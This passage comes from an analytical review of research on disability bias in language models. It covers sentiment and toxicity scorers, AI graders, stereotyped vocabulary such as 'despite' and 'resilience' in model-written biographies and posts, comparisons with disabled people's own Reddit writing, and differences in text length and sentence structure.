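Across the summaries, scores from the two remaining tools, regard and SiEBERT, were almost uncorrelated (0.09). As the summaries got longer, regard scored them as more positive and SiEBERT as more negative.

### Scorers that react to the word "blind"

The evidence that these tools are biased is older and more extensive for disability. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a comment is from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" scored 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. The effect was much smaller when phrases for disabled people replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 sentences from Reddit. On average, phrases that disability guidelines recommend raised the score by 0.007, and phrases they advise against raised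 it by 0.057.

A likely cause is the comments these tools learn from. In a public dataset of online comments, people labelled as toxic 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8% of all comments.

In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson tested four sentiment tools and two toxicity tools on 1,920 short sentences such as "I have a ___ friend". Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "attention deficit disorder", lowered VADER's score by 0.25 on average, probably because it scores words like "loss" as negative wherever they occur. Everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind" lowered it by only 0.05. With TextBlob, another word-based tool, everyday terms lowered the score by 0.21 and clinical terms didn't change it. A study that uses one of these tools could therefore get a different result just by writing "visual impairment" instead of "blind".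 The paper reports bias in all six tools, but the evidence against Google's sentiment tool is weak, because its score fell by 0.04 with clinical terms and by 0.05 with ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big".

These tests are several years old, and companies may have retrained some of the tools since. VADER, however, is a fixed word list that researchers still use. Anyone who scores matched pairs can repeat Rickman's check by inserting "blind" into finished texts and seeing whether the score changes. Hiding the identity words before scoring also helps, but it can miss related words, such as "impairment" or "loss" in a text about a blind lawyer.

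### AccessEval

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) scored the same answers with VADER, regard and an AI grader, so the three can be compared. They used GPT-4o to help write 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. Each question also had nine versions that mentioned a type of disability, 2,106 in all. For example, "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" became "How do I plan for an emergency fund as a person with Speech Impairments?"

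Panda and colleagues put all the questions to 21 models, none newer than early 2025. The AI grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, gave each answer up to ten points for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For each scorer, they counted the pairs in which the answer to the disability question did at least 5% worse than the answer to the neutral one. The table shows the percentage of such pairs for six of the models.

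| Model | Regard | VADER | AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 51 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 56 | 48 |
| Phi-4 | 61 | 50 | 41 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55 | 56 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52 | 58 | 57 |

Which models do badly depends on the scorer. Of the 21 models, Phi-4 has the worst result on regard and the best on VADER. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the second-worst result on VADER and the third-best from the AI grader. Panda and colleagues conclude that bias takes several distinct forms and that researchers should measure all of them. They may be right, but a lower sentiment score can be appropriate rather than a sign of bias. An answer about hotels for wheelchair users could score lower because it mentions stairs and narrow doors, and still be as useful as the neutral answer.

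The figures could also be partly due to chance. If scores varied at random, regardless of disability, the disability answer would still score lower in about half of all pairs, or slightly fewer after leaving out differences below 5%. For regard and VADER, the results for all 21 models lie between 47% and 62%, not far from what chance would produce. Panda and colleagues report statistically significant differences between the average scores, so chance is probably not the only cause, but the differences could still be small. It would help to know how many disability answers scored at least 5% higher.

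The AI grader's percentages aren't comparable with those in the other two columns. The grader tends to give whole-number scores, so many pairs will be ties, and chance alone would produce fewer drops than with a continuous score. It also used different instructions for disability questions and neutral ones. The disability instructions included checks for disability-specific accommodations and accessibility standards, and a sample review that gave 7 out of 10. The neutral instructions were more general, and their sample review gave 8. Some of the drop may come from this difference, since a fall from 8 to 7 exceeds the 5% threshold.

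The most convincing evidence in AccessEval is the answers themselves. Llama 3.1 8B suggested captions and sign-language interpreters for blind filmmakers, and recommended several credit cards on the basis of mental health programmes that don't exist. The AI grader detected both errors. They are serious inaccuracies, but they aren't stereotyped portrayals, which the grader's instructions didn't cover.

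### The case for AI graders

Unlike VADER, an AI grader can look for whatever its instructions describe. Researchers give it a coding scheme, a list of defined categories. *ABLEIST* (2025) offers eight categories for generated conversations about hiring. One is inspiration porn, which covers the sentence about Dana's courage despite its pleasant wording. Another is assuming that everyone with the same disability has the same abilities and limits.

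*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) uses a checklist to select test stories. Its items include describing someone as having battled their disability, mentioning the disability frequently, and using euphemisms such as "differently abled". Using a checklist like this means deciding some disputed questions in advance. For example, it also includes referring to people by their diagnosis, and a strict grader might apply that to "an autistic woman", although many autistic people prefer this wording.

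Cost is the main argument for automating the coding. AccessEval's questions produced about 49,000 answers, and three human annotators scored 1,200 of them. On that sample, the AI grader agreed closely with the humans (weighted kappa of 0.85). This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences in score more than small ones. However, the humans followed the same instructions as the grader, so the comparison can't reveal problems with those instructions.

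AI graders can also be fairly consistent. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) had four models rate 200 comments in 20 rounds, changing the order of the comments and the wording of the prompt. The ratings didn't differ significantly between rounds.

### Shared blind spots

A grader can give consistent ratings that are still wrong. Phutane and colleagues collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones from social media and research papers. They compared ratings from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier, with those of 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans. The next table gives the average ratings of the ableist comments on a ten-point scale.

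| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Three conventional toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, rated the same comments at about 4 or less on average. The language models' ratings were much closer to those of disabled people, but some of their largest errors concerned flattering remarks. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.7 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.8. They rated "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" at 8.4, while Gemini rated it at 2.6. Llama began many explanations by calling a comment "not ableist, but potentially condescending", and participants objected that condescension is a form of ableism.

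The models also overrated the ableism of a comment pointing out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.3, while Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, presumably because it contained the slur. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in four models asked to identify ableism towards autistic people. Those models relied on keywords, whereas human annotators considered the context and who was speaking. Such a grader might flag a story as ableist because Dana complains in it about being called inspiring.

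The instructions probably explain part of the gap between human and model ratings in Phutane and colleagues' study, because the human participants received definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models didn't. The question also matters, since GPT-4's average rating was too low for toxicity but close to the disabled raters' average for ableism. A detailed coding scheme might therefore improve a grader considerably, though the study didn't test one.

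A model may also grade its own writing too generously. AccessEval allows a rough check, because six of the 21 models belong to the same Qwen2.5 family as the grader. On average, 39.6% of their disability answers scored lower than the neutral ones, compared with 39.9% for the other 15 models, so there is no sign of favouritism. But this comparison would mostly miss a grader that gave every answer from its own family an extra point, because both answers in each pair would gain equally. It also can't detect a bias that all the models share. A model that has learned from its training data to treat praise for a blind lawyer's courage as normal may both write such praise and score it well.

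### What a proper validation would require

Phutane and colleagues had disabled people check the graders on comments written by humans. Panda and colleagues used model output, but they checked how their grader judged the quality of the answers, and their description of the annotators doesn't mention disability. To measure inspiration porn in generated profiles, a researcher needs disabled coders, model-written profiles and a coding scheme for stereotypes in the same test.

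Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point lower than disabled people did, so a grader that matches non-disabled coders may still be too lenient. Disabled people also disagree among themselves, so each text needs several coders, ideally including some with the disability in question. All of Phutane and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, so a grader that matches their ratings may not match those of disabled people in India.

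Human coders and the AI grader should also use the same definitions and the same scale. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), an audit of Western and Indian models, asked people to rate comments from 1 to 10 but models to rate them from 0 to 10.

Average scores alone aren't enough to judge a grader. Llama's average toxicity rating for the ableist comments was almost the same as the disabled raters', but their ratings of individual comments had a correlation of only 0.48. Percentages of agreement can mislead too. If coders find inspiration porn in 10 of 100 profiles, a grader that never reports any will still agree with them on 90% of the profiles. The researcher therefore needs to report, for each category, how many of the coders' cases the grader missed and how many of the grader's cases the coders rejected. The researcher should also report how closely the coders agreed with one another,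 since a grader can hardly match people more closely than they match each other.

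## What words do models use for disabled people, and do disabled people describe themselves that way?

Language models rely heavily on a small set of words for obstacles and the strength to overcome them when they write about disabled people. Researchers have found this vocabulary in model-written biographies, stories and social media posts, in English and Spanish. Disabled people who write about themselves on Reddit use quite different words. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people seldom visit a support forum just to introduce themselves.

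### Adding a disability to a biography

Wu and Ebling had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini expand 100 short biographies and then revise them to add a disability. They did this for five disabilities. The table shows some of the words that became significantly more frequent after the revision, excluding words that name the disability.

| Disability | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deafness | despite, inclusivity, challenges, proving, vibrations | despite, challenges, barriers, defied, expectations |
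| Blindness | despite, resilience, remarkable, inspiring, heightened | despite, remarkable, determination, tactile, defied |
| Physical disability | despite, challenges, resilience, adversity, inspiring | despite, challenges, resilience, perseverance, transcend |
| Intellectual disability | challenges, despite, remarkable, proving, inspiring | despite, challenges, determination, perseverance, remarkable |
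| Mental illness | challenges, awareness, despite, struggles, therapeutic | despite, struggles, resilience, courage, battling |

The full lists for all five disabilities and both models include "despite", "challenges" and "resilience". Nine of the ten lists include "overcoming", and eight include "determination". The two without "determination" are those for mental illness, which have "struggles" instead. GPT-4o-mini's lists also include "being" for deaf and blind people and "facing" for the other three groups, presumably from phrases such as "despite being blind" and "despite facing challenges". Wu and Ebling object to "despite" because it suggests that nobody would expect a disabled person to succeed.

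One biography is about Nikita Patel, who works in sociology, philosophy, literary criticism and poetry. In the version where she is deaf, she approaches all four fields "through the unique lens of her experience as a deaf person". In the version where she is blind, she is a critic with "a sensitivity honed through her tactile engagement with braille and auditory aids". In the version where she has a mental illness, she explores existential questions "through the lens of her own struggles". The user had said only that Patel was blind, and the model invented the connection with her work, although a blind critic might well draw on her blindness.

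The request to add a forgotten "important detail" may have encouraged this emphasis, since it would probably also lead a human writer to do more than mention the disability in passing. But it doesn't explain why the models presented the disability as an obstacle. They could instead have added a school for deaf children or a sign-language interpreter at a poetry reading.

VADER, the word-list scorer, gave the revised biographies slightly higher sentiment scores for several disabilities. Wu and Ebling don't consider the differences substantial, since all the biographies were already very positive. VADER is also bad at measuring differences between long, flattering texts. Under its formula, a revision that doubled the sum of a biography's word values from 10 to 20 would raise its score only from 0.93 to 0.98.

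### Similar phrases in Spanish stories and autism profiles

Desimone and Alonso Alemany found related phrases in Spanish stories by Llama 3.3, a model from December 2024. In one pair of prompts, Ana has a work meeting. One prompt describes her as a blind person and the other as a person wearing glasses. The next table gives translated expressions from the two passages they publish as examples. The ratios are calculated from their BiasScore, the logarithm of how many times more frequent an expression is in the disability stories than in the control stories.

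| Expression | BiasScore | More frequent in |
|---|---|---|
| adequate support | 4.42 | disability stories |
| inclusive and accessible | 4.42 | disability stories |
| barriers that might | 4.42 | disability stories |
| anyone can overcome | 3.38 | disability stories (29 times) |
| became an inspiration | 1.57 | disability stories (4.8 times) |
| reach their goals | 1.00 | disability stories (2.7 times) |
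| enjoy the scenery | −0.57 | control stories (1.8 times) |
| conversation and laughter | −0.65 | control stories (1.9 times) |
| share laughter | −0.97 | control stories (2.6 times) |

The first three expressions have no ratio because they all have the same score, which is probably the value that Desimone and Alonso Alemany substitute for an infinite score. "Adequate support" may therefore not have appeared in the control stories at all.

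In the high-scoring passage, Ana proves that anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and the right support, and her story inspires many people. The low-scoring passage is also about a disabled character, Juan, who uses a wheelchair. He stops to enjoy the scenery in a park, then passes families, couples and friends laughing together. Llama 3.3 can evidently write about a wheelchair user without turning the story into a lesson.

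Desimone and Alonso Alemany present this work as a proof of concept. It covers one model and one language, and the published expressions come from two passages chosen for their extreme scores, so they don't show what a typical story is like. Some of the expressions may also be apt. "Inclusive and accessible" could reasonably describe an office in a story about a blind employee, though Llama 3.3 used it to describe the whole world in Ana's story.

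Support is also a theme in profiles of autistic people. In *As an Autistic Person Myself*, Park, Min and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 invent three characters, choose one to be autistic, explain the choice and update the character's description. They ran this 800 times and analysed the wording of 200 responses. The model often credited autistic characters with a "unique perspective" that benefited customers, patients or colleagues. It also wrote that "with proper support and accommodations" a character called Tom "could still thrive". The word "still" suggests that he otherwise wouldn't. In another response, it proposed changing a character's personality: "Instead of being introverted, I would make him more socially awkward."

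Park and colleagues call this combination a "bias paradox", because the model stressed the importance of representing autistic people while describing them mostly in terms of deficits. Their prompt invited generalisations by asking the model to justify its choice of the autistic character. Some of the details were realistic, such as GPT-3.5's regular mentions of sensitivity to noise and light. Park and colleagues cite a figure of 74% for the share of autistic people who have sensory sensitivities, but they object that the model treated these as nearly universal and always in need of management.

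### Model posts and Reddit posts

These studies compare one set of model texts with another, so they can't show how disabled people would describe themselves. Bombieri and colleagues instead compared model-written posts with real ones, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model wrote 360 posts as a disabled person and 360 as "a person". Every post contained a self-introduction followed by something else, such as a description of the day's activities.

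The human posts came from six Reddit forums, one about disability in general and the others about blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy and depression. Bombieri and colleagues had Mixtral select first-person posts in which the writers mentioned their own disability. Three people then checked a random sample, which left 1,250 posts.

VADER classified 99.7% of GPT-4o-mini's disability posts and 96.4% of Gemini's as positive, with Mixtral in between. It classified 53% of the Reddit posts as negative and almost all the others as positive. These categories are crude because a post counts as negative if its word values add up to less than about −0.2, so a post expressing mild annoyance can get the same label as one expressing despair.

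Bombieri and colleagues also used a classifier that detects signs of depression. It found moderate signs in 26% of the Reddit posts and severe signs in 20%. Among the model posts, it found moderate signs in 15 by Gemini, one by Mixtral and none by GPT-4o-mini, and no severe signs. According to Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025), in *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, an earlier version of the study, the model posts with signs of depression were all written as a person with depression. Each model wrote 60 such posts, so the classifier found signs of depression in only a quarter of Gemini's.

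The next table lists the ten most distinctive words on each side, with their z-scores. It includes only words from the lexicon of emotional associations that Bombieri and colleagues used as a filter.

| Models writing as disabled people | Disabled Reddit users |
|---|---|
| share (19.1) | job (10.2) |
| community (17.1) | pain (9.1) |
| unique (11.0) | school (8.8) |
| inclusion (10.7) | disabled (7.7) |
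| love (10.5) | worse (7.1) |
| journey (10.4) | bad (7.1) |
| excited (9.6) | doctor (6.9) |
| grateful (9.3) | vision (6.6) |
| inclusive (9.3) | hate (6.3) |
| forward (9.0) | ill (6.2) |

Some of these words reflect the study's method more than the writers. The prompts told the models to write a post "sharing" their experiences, emotions or thoughts, or "asking the community a question", which probably explains much of why "share" and "community" stand out in the models' posts. The software evidently removed apostrophes, since the word lists contain forms like "dont" and "theyll", so in the Reddit posts "ill" may often be "I'll" and "hell" could sometimes be "he'll". Bombieri and colleagues interpret "ill" and "hell" as signs of sickness and suffering, but "pain", "doctor" and "hospital" support the same point without this ambiguity.

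The appendix gives the lists without the emotion filter. The most distinctive Reddit word is "I", with a z-score of 20.4. "They", "she" and "he" all score above 11, and the list also includes "parents", "mom", "boss" and "coworkers". "Everyone", "world", "others" and "our" are more common in the model posts. Disabled Reddit users seem to write about particular people in their lives, while the models' personas address the public. The Reddit list also contains "insurance", "rent", "paperwork" and "SSDI", the American disability insurance programme, as well as "lol" and a lot of swearing.

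"Despite", "resilience", "obstacles" and "overcome" are significantly more frequent in the model posts than on Reddit. Most of these words also appear in Wu and Ebling's biographies, although here nobody asked the model to add a forgotten detail. "Define" is also on the list, probably from sentences saying that a disability doesn't define someone, as in the invented profile of Dana Reyes.

The Reddit users also wrote "disabled" more often than the models, which favoured "disability". This could reflect a preference among the users for identity-first wording. *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of ableist language about autism, cites a survey in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred terms like "autistic person" to "person with autism". But the prompts used person-first phrases such as "a person with a disability", and the models may have repeated them.

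Bombieri and colleagues also read some of the posts and noticed that the models' posts often moved from challenge to growth to acceptance. Writing as a blind person, GPT-4o-mini said that "my journey has had its challenges" and then described the opportunities it had opened up. One author on the blindness forum remembered hating every blind pupil at school. The author came to see the hatred as directed at themselves, but this insight is uncomfortable and the excerpt draws no uplifting message from it.

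### Which words are specific to disability?

Models may write cheerful posts for every persona, disabled or not. In the table below, the first column compares the models' disability posts with Reddit. To check for general cheerfulness, the second compares them with the models' posts for generic personas, whose prompts said only "a person". A negative z-score in the second column means that the word was more frequent in the generic posts.

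| Word | Against Reddit | Against generic personas |
|---|---|---|
| inclusion | 10.70 | 9.25 |
| unique | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| proud | 8.21 | 5.94 |
| despite | 5.36 | 4.52 |
| resilience | 7.31 | 2.21 |
| excited | 9.64 | −7.19 |
| passionate | 7.24 | −8.07 |
| inspire | 4.44 | −4.15 |

The first five words set the disability posts apart from both other groups, so the models associate them with disability. The last three are more typical of the generic posts. Bombieri and colleagues cite "inspire" as a sign of inspiration porn, but the models used it even more when they weren't writing as disabled people. In these posts it seems to be part of a general social media style. "Despite", "proud" and "resilience" are stronger evidence that the models stereotype disabled people.

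Several of the words typical of generic posts concern leisure, such as "hiking" (8.6), "photography" (7.0) and "sourdough" (6.7). The paper contradicts itself about work. According to the abstract, the models associate careers and entertainment more with non-disabled people, but according to one sentence in the discussion, they talk more about work and everyday pleasures when they pretend to be disabled. The word lists support the abstract. "Project", "work", "productive", "profession", "deadlines" and "career" are all significantly more frequent in the generic posts, and the disability posts have no work theme.

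The published work theme makes the difference look larger than it is. Its three highest-scoring words are "wait", "status" and "relevant". "Wait" probably comes from "can't wait", and "status" was in one of the prompts for generic personas but in none for disabled ones. Even without these words, the models gave disabled personas less to say about work than they gave generic personas. One would expect the opposite from the Reddit posts, whose writers often discussed work. "Job" is the posts' most distinctive word in the emotion lexicon, and "unemployed", "fired" and "boss" are on the Reddit list too. Much of what people wrote about work was probably about the difficulty of finding or keeping it.

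Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models' disability posts are idealised, yet sadder than the generic ones. In all three models, the disability posts contained a smaller share of words associated with joy and a larger share associated with sadness. Some of this difference may come from naming the disability. "Disability", "blindness", "palsy" and "depression" are all in the emotion lexicon, and presumably few of them are associated with joy. A post could therefore count as sadder merely because its author mentions being disabled, much as the word "blind" can lower a sentiment tool's score. Removing these words before counting would show how much of the difference remains.

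### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

People often post on a disability forum because something has gone wrong, and they have less reason to post there about a pleasant day at work. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums describe themselves as places to share experiences and make friends, and weren't designed for complaints. But the researchers' own list of distinctive Reddit words includes "advice", "wondering", "vent" and "rant", so many posters were evidently asking for help or venting frustration.

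Only 204 of the 1,250 posts came from the depression forum, the most obvious source of distress. Even if VADER classified all of them as negative, it must have classified at least 44% of the posts from the other five forums as negative too. By the same reasoning, at least 36% of the other posts showed signs of depression. In the earlier version of the study, posts showing signs of depression came from all six forums. Removing the depression forum would therefore not make the Reddit posts look like the models' posts. It wouldn't make them representative of disabled people either, because the other forums also attract people with problems.

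The two kinds of post also differ in genre, because the models had to introduce themselves, whereas the Reddit users only had to mention their disability somewhere. A disabled person joining a new social network might also write that they were excited to connect with everyone. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no posts by non-disabled Reddit users. If such posts were also about half negative, the contrast would have more to do with Reddit than with disability.

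A fairer study would give people the same instructions as the models. Disabled and non-disabled volunteers, recruited from the general population instead of from forums, would each write a post introducing themselves and describing their day. For any word, a researcher could then calculate

excess = δ(models) − δ(people)

where δ is the difference in log-odds between the disabled and the generic posts. If the models used "proud" four times as often for disabled personas, and disabled volunteers used it twice as often as the others, the excess would be ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. The models would then be exaggerating a real difference by a factor of two. Recruiting on this scale is possible. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, and concluded that models misrepresent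 groups and make their members seem too alike.

Even this design would cover only one genre. Disabled people may well be upbeat when they introduce themselves and angry when they write to an insurer that has rejected a claim. A model that used an upbeat tone for both would pass a test on introductions but still misrepresent how disabled people write to insurers.

Another option is to hold the content constant. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite each of 2,120 Reddit sentences related to autism twice without changing its meaning, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. The main comparison covers seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

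The autistic and neurotypical versions were both about 0.30 more positive than the original on a scale from −1 to 1. The autistic version was only 0.01 more positive than the neurotypical one, which Rizvi and colleagues consider negligible. This suggests that models make people sound more positive whether or not they are autistic. The autistic version also kept slightly less of the original wording, with an overlap score 0.019 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

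However, many of the outputs weren't proper rewrites. Gemma 3 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 often produced headings or descriptions of the task. If a heading replaces an angry sentence, the sentiment rises from negative to neutral even though the model hasn't made the sentence more cheerful. Mistral NeMo often returned the label "Rewritten Sentence:" with nothing after it, but only for the autistic voice. This failure may account for much of the difference in wording. The study's design is better than its results and is worth repeating with larger models that follow the instructions.

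### How disabled readers judge the portrayals

Disabled people could find a model's description acceptable even if it differs from how they write. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that no disabled readers assessed the posts in their study. They add that one person might appreciate being portrayed as an example of resilience, while another might find it disrespectful to their pain.

In an influential early study from 2023, Gadiraju and colleagues held focus groups with disabled people about a language model's answers. The study's title, "I wouldn't say offensive but...", quotes a participant. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), participants found the answers subtly offensive and reductive. Park and colleagues, describing the same study, report that the model portrayed disabled people as lacking agency and needing help, and disability as something to fix. Models have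 changed a great deal since then, so the study is mainly useful as a record of what readers objected to.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* reports newer judgements of short stories by GPT-4o. In the first part of the study, 110 disabled people each read a story about a character with a disability like their own and rated every sentence for ableism. One story is about a blind woman called Emily who makes coffee, and as the smell fills the room, "Emily felt a sense of accomplishment". More than 100 others took part in the second part of the study, and a third of them called this sentence ableist. They objected that it praised her too much, treated her like a child and implied low expectations of her life.

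This is close to Stella Young's complaint about congratulating disabled people for getting out of bed, yet two thirds of the participants didn't label the sentence as ableist. That result is more surprising because the researchers kept generating each story until at least two of three pilot readers with the relevant disability agreed that it contained ableism. Because the stories were selected this way, the study can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o writes ableist ones. All 110 people in the first part had a university degree and some training in diversity or disability issues, so their ratings may not match those of other disabled readers.

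The most recent models that disabled readers have judged in these studies are from 2025. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, collected 525 responses from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and the slightly older Phi-4. They developed their categories of harm with disabled people, more than 100 of whom took part in workshops. Four evaluators with experience of disability then judged the responses, with two evaluators per response, without knowing which model had produced each one. Three of the evaluators were the researchers, who work at Microsoft, the developer of Phi-4.

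The two evaluators agreed on 382 responses and judged 17.5% of them harmful. Stereotyping accounted for 42% of the harmful responses, more than any other category. These rates don't describe everyday use, because over half of the 175 prompts were written to provoke a harmful answer, for example by asking for reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. For ordinary questions, 13.9% of responses were judged harmful. Two automatic filters, one from OpenAI and one trained on hate speech, flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the evaluators had judged harmful.

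The evaluators often disagreed. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical dangers and stereotyping. It was lowest, at 0.09, for "pity and glorification", the category closest to inspiration porn. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 33 responses (11 prompts for each of three models). Kim and colleagues argue that the guidelines didn't cause this disagreement, because the same guidelines worked well for clearer kinds of harm. They attribute it to real disagreement among disabled people about when praise or sympathy becomes harmful.

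The choice of terms adds to the disagreement. Kim and colleagues note that "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English, and that "impairment" is central to human-rights documents, although many communities avoid it because it sounds clinical. Evaluators also tended to rate harms related to their own disability highest. A blind reader and an autistic reader might therefore judge the same profile of Dana Reyes differently, and reporting only their average rating would hide the difference.

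## Do length and sentence structure change too?

There is much less evidence about length and sentence structure than about vocabulary. In one study, models wrote clearly longer posts for disabled personas, but in another, their letters for men and women were about the same length. Linguists have good theories about which constructions convey stereotypes, but researchers have rarely counted those constructions in model-written texts about different groups.

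Most researchers who parse generated text compare it with human writing. A survey, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), lists five studies that found a difference in syntactic complexity, and in four of them the models' sentences were more complex. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also compares model sentences with human ones, using newer models that include Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Neither paper shows whether a model builds its sentences differently when writing about a blind lawyer than when writing about a sighted one.

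Some studies compare groups by varying the age of the writer the model imitates. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), models described birds and cars while impersonating people of different ages. As the persona got older, the school grade needed to read the descriptions rose from about the 4th to the 9th for birds and from the 3rd to about the 10th for cars. *Syntactic Evolution in Language Usage* (2025) parsed 1,000 texts that GPT-4 wrote for different age groups. Their complexity varied with age, though not in quite the same way as in human blogs. The texts were at most 20 words long, which leaves little syntax to measure. Some of these differences are appropriate, because young children do use simpler sentences than adults. Neither study shows how a model would describe a child or an old person to someone else.

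### Length

Bombieri and colleagues report the average length of the posts that three models wrote as disabled people and as "a person". The table gives their figures in tokens.

| Model | Disabled personas | Generic personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 243 | 180 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 222 | 184 | 21% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 248 | 181 | 37% |

The posts by disabled Reddit users averaged 208 tokens, so all three models wrote more than the people they were imitating. The differences in the table are probably too large to be random variation between posts. Even if post length had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the difference between two averages of 360 posts each would have a standard error of only about 7.

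The prompts may explain part of the gap, because one pair was about experiences related to the persona's "disability" or "status", and a disability gives the model more to write about than a word that could mean almost anything. But this pair produced only a sixth of the posts. For it to account for the whole gap, its disability posts would have to be longer than their counterparts by about 230 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and about 400 tokens for Mixtral, which seems unlikely.

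The other requests were worded the same for both kinds of persona, but every prompt also asked for an introduction, and someone described only as "a person" has little to introduce. Bombieri and colleagues also report that the generic posts usually recount a single day, without the progression from challenge to acceptance common in the disability posts. One of Gemini's generic personas lists yoga, laundry, a freelance project and homemade pasta. Gemini's autistic persona explains several sensory sensitivities, expresses pride in being autistic and ends by calling for a more inclusive world. The explanation is relevant to an introduction, but the closing appeal is harder to justify. Average lengths for each prompt would help to separate these causes, but the paper gives only overall averages.

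A newer study found no such difference for gender. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025 to write recommendation letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. The 30 pairs of prompts differed only in the applicant's name (Hannah or Eric) and pronouns. The letters averaged 310 words for Hannah and 305 for Eric, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.36). When they called every applicant Alex and varied only the pronouns, the letters averaged 317 words for women and 310 for men, which wasn't a significant difference either.

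Thirty pairs are a small sample, but enough to rule out a large difference in length. The averages and the p-value for Hannah and Eric imply a standard error of about 6 words, so a true difference of more than about 17 words, or 6%, is unlikely. The smallest gap in the study of disability, 21%, would be about 64 words here.

These results don't contradict each other. Replacing "Eric" with "Hannah" adds no information, while mentioning a disability adds a fact that the model can explain. Letters of recommendation also have a fairly standard length.

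Mao and colleagues also counted grammatical words with LIWC, a program that sorts words into fixed categories. The letters about Hannah contained more auxiliary verbs than those about Eric (4.7% of words, compared with 4.2%) and more personal pronouns (10.5%, compared with 9.8%). The researchers suggest that the auxiliaries might be hedging, as in "she could become a good surgeon". But words such as "may" and "might" were no more common in the letters about Hannah, and neither grammatical difference reappeared in the letters about Alex. Excluding categories of explicitly gendered words, four of the 60 comparisons across the two experiments were significant, when about three would be expected by chance.

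### What "despite" does

The word "despite" is one of the most consistent findings in texts about disability, and its effect is partly grammatical:

> Despite being blind, Dana Reyes won the case.

A sentence of the form "despite A, B" asserts both A and B. It also presupposes, or takes for granted, that A would normally make B less likely. This assumption remains when the sentence becomes a question. "Did Dana Reyes win the case despite being blind?" leaves open whether she won, but still assumes that blindness counted against her. Answering yes or no doesn't challenge that assumption. "Despite being sighted, Dana Reyes won the case" sounds like a joke because hardly anyone expects sighted lawyers to lose.

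A writer can mention Dana's blindness without this assumption. "Dana Reyes, who is blind, won the case" states the same two facts without setting one against the other, although readers may still wonder why the writer mentioned her blindness. "Dana Reyes, who read the exhibits in braille, won the case" presents her blindness as part of how she works. A third version keeps the concession but changes the obstacle: "Despite receiving the braille exhibits only that morning, Dana Reyes won the case." The difficulty is now the late delivery, which fits the social model of disability, whereas the original sentence fits the medical model. Whether a concession is a stereotype therefore depends largely on what follows "despite".

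In one post collected by Bombieri and colleagues, Mixtral writes as a person with depression who hopes for a life that is "meaningful and fulfilling despite the challenges I face". Depression does make it harder to find life fulfilling, so this concession is easier to defend than one implying that blind lawyers lose cases. Word counts can't separate these uses, but a researcher could use a parser to extract the phrase that follows each "despite", then sort the phrases into disabilities, external barriers and everything else. Words such as "although" and "but" can express the same idea, so they would need the same treatment.

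The position of the phrase may matter too. Beukeboom and Burgers cite research showing that speakers tend to mention what they regard as known before what they regard as new. A sentence that opens with "Despite being blind" may therefore present the low expectation as one everyone already shares.

### Grammar that generalises

Beukeboom and Burgers developed the Social Categories and Stereotypes Communication framework to explain how wording of this kind spreads stereotypes. In their account, language supports the beliefs that a group is a coherent unit, that its members have certain traits, and that these traits are part of their nature. These beliefs also affect language. When experimenters led parents to believe that the Zarpies, the invented people in the picture book, were a distinct kind of people, the parents made more general statements about Zarpies to their children.

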